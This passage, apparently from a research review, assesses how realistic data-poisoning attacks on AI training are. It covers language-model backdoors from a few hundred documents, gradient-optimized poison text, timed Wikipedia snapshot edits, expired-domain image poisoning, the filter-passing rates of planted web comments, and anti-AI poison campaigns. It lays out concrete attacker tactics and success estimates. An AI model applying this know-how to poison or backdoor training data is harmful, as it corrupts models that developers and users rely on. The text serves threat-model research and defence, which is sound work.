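The informed judge flagged at most 5.8% of the examples. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from even the strongest defenses marginal, but this understates the effect of paraphrasing. On GPT-4.1 Mini, paraphrasing cut the rate for Reagan from 78% to 24%, though it didn't help against the attack in favor of the United Kingdom. A classifier trained on samples of the actual poison stopped one of the four attacks on that model.

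This attacker needs little knowledge of the victim's model but a lot of control over its data. In the main experiments, every training example was poisoned. Success also depended on the proportion of poisoned examples rather than their number, unlike in Souly and colleagues' experiments. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. One possible reason is that this poison has no trigger to set it apart, so clean answers to similar questions counteract it. Hiding a few hundred such examples in a large public dataset would probably achieve little.

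### Gradient-optimized text

*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) adapted gradient matching from images to pretraining text. The method makes a model give a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appears in the training data. The researchers intended it to help dataset owners detect that someone has trained on their data. Because words are discrete, they optimized probabilities over tokens and then sampled the poison text from them.

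Under the threat model, the poisoner knows the victim's architecture and tokenizer. In practice, making the poisons also required a clean model trained with similar hyperparameters and infrastructure. The victim started from a different initialization than that model, so the poisoner didn't know the seed. With less than 0.005% of the tokens poisoned, a 1.4-billion-parameter model gave the secret responses so reliably that an unpoisoned model would have had about a $10^{-55}$ chance of doing as well.

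The attacker didn't need to know the model's exact size. When the victim had 135 million parameters, poisons made on a model of the same size gave a p-value of about $8 \times 10^{-4}$, and poisons made on the 1.4-billion-parameter model gave $3 \times 10^{-11}$, which is much stronger evidence of poisoning. Bouaziz and colleagues didn't test transfer to other tokenizers. A different tokenizer could seriously weaken the attack, because it would split the same text into different tokens.

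Putting the secret prompt and response directly into the data worked better than the optimized poisons and needed no surrogate. The poisoner's only gain from the extra knowledge is that the victim can't find the secret by searching the data. This concealment was limited, because the poisons were visibly garbled and a standard quality classifier rejected all of them.

### What still stands in the attacker's way

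An attacker can plant a simple backdoor without knowing the architecture, the random seed or most of the training recipe. It is harder to predict whether the poisons will reach training. Souly et al., Hu et al. and Bouaziz et al. all put their poisons straight into the training data, so their success rates don't account for poisons that filters would remove.

A victim's filter doesn't remove text at random. If one poison looks like low-quality text, the others probably do too, and planting more of them won't help. If the filter did remove 90% of the poisons at random, an attacker who needed 250 would have to plant about 2,500. Hu and colleagues argue that poisons written as ordinary prose leave filters little to detect, but they don't report testing a filter. They also cite work showing that planted text can get through realistic web-crawling pipelines.

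The attacker also doesn't know whether or how the victim will remove repeated text from the training data, a step called deduplication. This could defeat an attack that relies on copies, like that of Bouaziz and colleagues, who inserted their poisons repeatedly. Souly and colleagues put different text around the trigger in each document, so a filter for exact duplicates would have kept the documents. A stricter filter that looks for shared phrases might catch the trigger.

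Post-training is harder to plan for than filtering, because developers usually keep the data private and an attacker can't compensate for the effects of this training just by adding more poisoned examples. The attacker can guess that a developer will train against harmful answers and choose a behavior that such training is unlikely to cover. But without querying the finished model, the attacker can't tell whether the backdoor survived.

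## What a real attacker could learn about a training run

Researchers who assume that an attacker has partial knowledge of the victim often defend the assumption as realistic. *Security-First AI* (2025) states the usual argument that some, but not all, information gets out through open-source code or shared benchmarks. For poisoning, this suggests that attackers can guess the training recipe but not the random seed. Whether that is true depends on who trains the model and when the attacker has to act.

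### Four kinds of victim

An open research project may publish nearly everything about a training run. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) calls a project "fully open" if it releases its weights, training data, code and documented recipes. *Pythia* (2023) reports that all its models saw their training data in the same order, and that outsiders can match each checkpoint to the exact data behind it. *OLMo* (2024) lists the training code, more than 500 checkpoints, the logged metrics, and tools that show what the model saw at each step among its releases. *Olmo 3* (2025) compares its models with two other fully open families, Marin and Apertus, and *SwaFlow* (2026) comes with the data order, the configuration of every run and 386 complete training states.

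A company that follows a standard public recipe reveals less. An attacker can read the recipe's training script and learn the architecture and default settings, but not what the company changed.

A commercial fine-tuning service hides much of its training procedure, but anyone can pay to use it. An attacker can upload a trial dataset and check whether the poisons work, as researchers have done with Google's AutoML and OpenAI's fine-tuning interface. The attacker doesn't need to know the hidden settings if the victim's job uses the same ones. The trial won't match the victim's run exactly, because the victim has different data and may choose different settings where customers have a choice.

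Normally, only staff at a closed frontier lab know the details of its training runs. Outsiders may not even know what data the lab has. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that operators of commercial crawlers, including AI companies, don't publish what their crawlers fetch or what they store.

The table shows who could know each part of the run.

| Item | Open project | Company with a public recipe | Fine-tuning service | Closed lab |
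|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | anyone | anyone who guesses the recipe | provider | staff |
| Hyperparameters | anyone | the same, if the company kept the defaults | provider, and customer in part | staff |
| Augmentation | anyone | the same, if the company kept the defaults | provider | staff |
| Stopping rule | anyone | company; outsiders can guess the number of epochs | provider, and customer in part | staff |
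| Seed | probably anyone, from the code | company; outsiders if it is a default | provider | staff |
| Data order | anyone | company | provider | staff |

### Poisons often come before the recipe

Most of what open projects publish describes a run that has already finished. It helps an attacker only if someone repeats the training on data that the attacker can still change. People do reuse these runs. Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's training from old checkpoints, and anyone can do the same with SwaFlow's training states. But someone who wants to repeat a run will normally also use the archived data, which an outsider can't alter.

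Some image datasets are more exposed because they contain only web addresses and captions, so each user has to download the images again. But a published seed may still not reproduce the old data order. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues found in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that 2.9 million of the 3.3 million images in one such dataset were still online. Someone who downloaded it in 2023 would therefore have had fewer images than someone who downloaded it in 2018, so the same seed would have shuffled them differently.

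Another problem for an attacker who plants poisons on the web is that the victim may not have chosen a recipe yet. COYO-700M, an image dataset, took nearly a year just to collect, and users trained on it later still. In a more extreme case, SwaFlow's models learn to turn noise into text instead of predicting the next token, but they trained on Dolma 3, the same corpus as Olmo 3, which came out almost a year earlier. Anyone who had poisoned web pages in that corpus would have needed poisons that also worked on this unusual design.

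### Predicting when someone will copy the web

A web attacker may need to know when someone will collect the data. Carlini and colleagues studied two attacks that differ in this respect.

Split-view poisoning is the expired-domain attack from the first section, in which the new owner serves different images from the old addresses. The attacker needs the list of web addresses, which the dataset's maintainers publish, but doesn't need to know when anyone will download the images, because every download after the purchase gets the new ones. In 2023, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of each dataset for $60 a year or less. To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought several of the domains, served no images and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

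The other attack, frontrunning, does depend on timing. Wikipedia's editors revert most vandalism quickly, but many datasets use periodic snapshots of the site, and a bad edit that gets into a snapshot stays there. English Wikipedia starts a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month. The process takes nearly a day and copies articles in a regular order, so the attacker can estimate when it will reach article $i$:

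$$t_i \approx t_0 + (t_i' - t_0').$$

Here $t_0$ is the start of the new snapshot, and $t_0'$ and $t_i'$ are the corresponding times for the previous one. If the last snapshot reached an article after nine hours, the next one should too. Most predictions were within about 30 minutes of the best available estimate of the true time.

The attacker has to edit a Wikipedia article late enough that editors don't revert the change before the snapshot, but early enough that the snapshot includes it. From records of past edits, Carlini and colleagues conservatively estimated that 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits would get into the English snapshot. Across the other languages they checked, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. Bans and limits on editing would reduce the number of articles an attacker could reach, while repeated attempts on the same article would raise the chance of success.

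An attacker who knows $t_i$ to within half an hour learns nothing from it about $T$, the step at which a victim's training stops. Many training runs, with different recipes, can also use the same snapshot over several years.

Carlini and colleagues tested whether poisons would work when the attacker knew nothing about the training run. They replaced 1,000 images per target in their own copy of LAION-400M, then trained a model on it to match images with captions. The attacker couldn't change the captions but could choose images whose captions already suited the attack, so the poisons were much like mislabeled images. The model gave the attacker's label to six of ten target images. In another test, nine of ten harmless images were classified as explicit. Neither attack needed a surrogate. Because all these results come from one trained model, they don't show how much success depends on the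 seed.

### Filters that anyone can test

The dataset builder's filters may matter more than the training recipe to an attacker who posts text on the web. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) study an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites. This attacker has no access to the victim's code, data or weights, but can run filtering tools that developers have released.

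Graf and colleagues found comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. When they replaced those comments with poisons in their own copies, 71.9% survived the step that extracts text from a page, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters used for Dolma 3. The chance that a randomly chosen page carries a poison into the dataset is therefore about

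$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013.$$

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training data, which was enough for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. But they posted nothing on real websites, some of which may block automated comments, and they tested only one set of filters. A closed lab's filters could let through many more poisoned documents or far fewer.

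They also note that open-data projects reveal their exact sources and filters, but leave open how much this helps an attacker. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest it could help a lot. They tested text from crawler tarpits, which trap AI crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. A trivial change in punctuation raised the share that survived filtering from 16.4% to 91.9%. An attacker who can run the filters can find such a change without knowing anything about the model.

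Getting poisoned text into the dataset doesn't guarantee a lasting effect. Graf and colleagues trained models on data in which 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned to favor one brand over another. In their largest model (1.3 billion parameters), this raised the preference for the attacker's brand by 19.0 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after instruction tuning on clean data.

### What practitioners report

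The most direct evidence about victims comes from a survey in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023). Between April and July 2023, 271 people who worked with AI in industry filled out an anonymous questionnaire, and 201 of them answered every question. Those with several AI projects described only one. The questions covered whether third parties could access the training data, model parameters, test data and outputs, and how much of the training data came from public sources.

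Only 6.6% of the respondents said that outsiders could access their training data, and 71.6% said they couldn't. This casts doubt on threat models in which the attacker has the complete clean dataset, as in several of the papers compared earlier.

An attacker who can't read a dataset may still be able to add to it. Among the respondents whose training data was inaccessible, 47.1% used no public data, but 17.4% took more than half of their data from public sources. In that last group, an outsider might have influenced much of the dataset without seeing it.

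Grosse and colleagues also compared the answers with published attacks. Of 16 poisoning papers in a survey of computer vision attacks, 13 described attacks that altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, and the other three described attacks that altered more. At most 10.7% of the respondents took between 10% and 30% of their data from public sources. (This is an upper limit because the answer options skipped the range from 15% to 25%.) About 30% used no public data. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume the attacker can do more than is realistic. Even the share of public data overstates how much an attacker could alter, since no attacker is likely to control all of it.

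The survey provides only indirect evidence about the training recipe. Of the respondents, 88.8% used open-source code, so an attacker could reasonably guess that the victim follows a public recipe, but 90.5% also wrote their own code. Almost half (48.1%) fine-tuned third-party models. The questionnaire had no questions about hyperparameters, augmentation, stopping rules or seeds, so it can't show how often companies keep the default settings.

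The sample also differs from the victims in most poisoning experiments. More than half of the respondents worked with inputs that had 10 to 1,000 features, fewer than the 3,072 color values in a CIFAR-10 image. Most respondents worked for companies based in Europe or North America, and the answers date from 2023.

### Poisoning in the wild

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already bought expired domains to poison a dataset. In one dataset, they found one domain that had a new owner and served different images, but the owner was a speculator showing advertisements. They found no suspicious cases in LAION-400M.

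More recent attempts come from people who oppose AI. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, January 2026) describes a project that gives website owners an endless supply of faulty text and code to serve to AI crawlers. Its organizers say they want to damage machine intelligence because they consider it a threat to humanity.

Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 samples of Poison Fountain's output, checked 322 by hand, and found errors such as false facts or broken logic in 68.0% of those 322. The public filters used for StarCoder2, a set of code models, passed 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. The filters mainly check the form of the code, not whether it is correct.

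Little of this material seems to have reached Common Crawl. Between January and June 2026, the archive stored 564 different documents from three poisoning or tarpit sites, all run by the tools' developers. Only 14 of the documents came from Poison Fountain's own feed. The only independent Poison Fountain site that Zhang and colleagues checked did not appear in the archive. They also found one tarpit page in FineWeb, a published training dataset. These cases show that poisons can get into training data, but Zhang and colleagues didn't trace the output into a trained model, so there is no evidence here that it has changed a model's behavior.

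AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group that tries to feed false claims to language models. DuckDuckGo's AI search summary once repeated the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. But a search summary can draw on current web pages, so the error doesn't show that anyone poisoned a model's training data.

None of these campaigns appears to have used information about a particular training run. Their organizers needed to know how to attract crawlers and produce plausible text.

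### Insiders and repeated attempts

Attackers who work for AI companies may know much more, including their employers' architectures, filters and training plans. Landymore cites a report in *The Register*, whose source said that Poison Fountain's members work for major US AI companies. But Poison Fountain doesn't seem to rely on inside knowledge, since any website owner can serve the same material to any crawler.

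An insider could also change the training code, and an outsider might do so through tampered software, as in the dropout attack described earlier. Grosse and colleagues cite similar attacks that use manipulated libraries to control the initial weights or the order of the data.

A leak could give an outsider the same information as an insider, but once the run has finished, a leaked configuration is no more useful than a published one. Attackers can also learn from a finished model by querying it. Grosse and colleagues mention methods that use a network's responses to specially made inputs to deduce architectural choices, such as whether it uses dropout. In their survey, 39.5% of respondents said that outsiders could query their model. In Duddu and colleagues' framework, a poisoner can make another attacker's later attack on the finished model easier. An attacker would learn more about the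 recipe if the cooperation ran the other way, with someone querying the current model to help a poisoner attack the next version.

Repeated attempts can make up for not knowing the seed. Suppose a poison stays in a public dataset and works in one training run out of ten. If 20 victims train on the dataset independently, the chance that it works on at least one of them is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88.$$

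This helps an attacker who would accept any victim, but not one who needs a particular company's scanner to let a particular bag through. An attacker with a single victim has to wait for the next model, though a website operator can change the poisons in the meantime. Poison Fountain's developer announced 11 new versions of its generator between February and June 2026, and each took effect without any action by the participating websites.

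### How good the guesses are

An attacker can most plausibly guess the architecture when the victim fine-tunes a public model, as nearly half of the respondents in the 2023 survey did. The attacker can then craft poisons on the most popular models and may have the victim's exact starting weights. Researchers who assume that an outsider knows a closed lab's architecture do so mainly to make experiments easier.

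Attackers can get plausible learning rates and batch sizes from public scripts. These studies did not measure how often companies keep the defaults, so the assumption that the attacker knows the exact values has little direct support. The assumption probably matters little in experiments on image classifiers, where a wrong guess reduced MetaPoison's success only slightly. In fine-tuning a language model, however, the learning rate can change the number of poisoned examples needed severalfold.

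An attacker can reasonably guess that an ordinary image classifier will be trained with random crops and flips, because this augmentation improves accuracy so much. Other processing is harder to predict. Zhang and colleagues cite work showing that simple processing such as upscaling weakens the protective changes that tools like Glaze and Nightshade make to artists' images. With text, the victim might have a model rewrite the training data. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed unnatural poisons, such as those meant to cause nonsense, but kept about two thirds of the planted claims about brands. An attacker who doesn't know whether the victim rewrites its data is therefore better off planting natural-sounding claims.

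The assumption that the attacker knows the stopping time has the weakest support. A public script may give the number of epochs, but if the victim uses a patience rule or keeps the best checkpoint, the outcome also depends on the victim's own validation data. Crafting poisons for a victim that always stops at the same epoch simplifies an experiment, but an outsider would rarely know that epoch.

Seeds are easier to guess than the usual argument suggests, because people often leave them at a default or reuse a favorite number. Zhang and colleagues used 42 for three separate random samples. But a correct guess helps only an attacker who can replay the run exactly, and few outsiders could. So the assumption that the attacker can't predict the victim's random choices is realistic for nearly all outsiders, even if the seed is obvious.

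The data order is even harder to predict, because it depends on the finished dataset as well as the seed. An attacker who plants text on the web has to do so before the victim filters the data, removes duplicates and puts the remaining documents in order.
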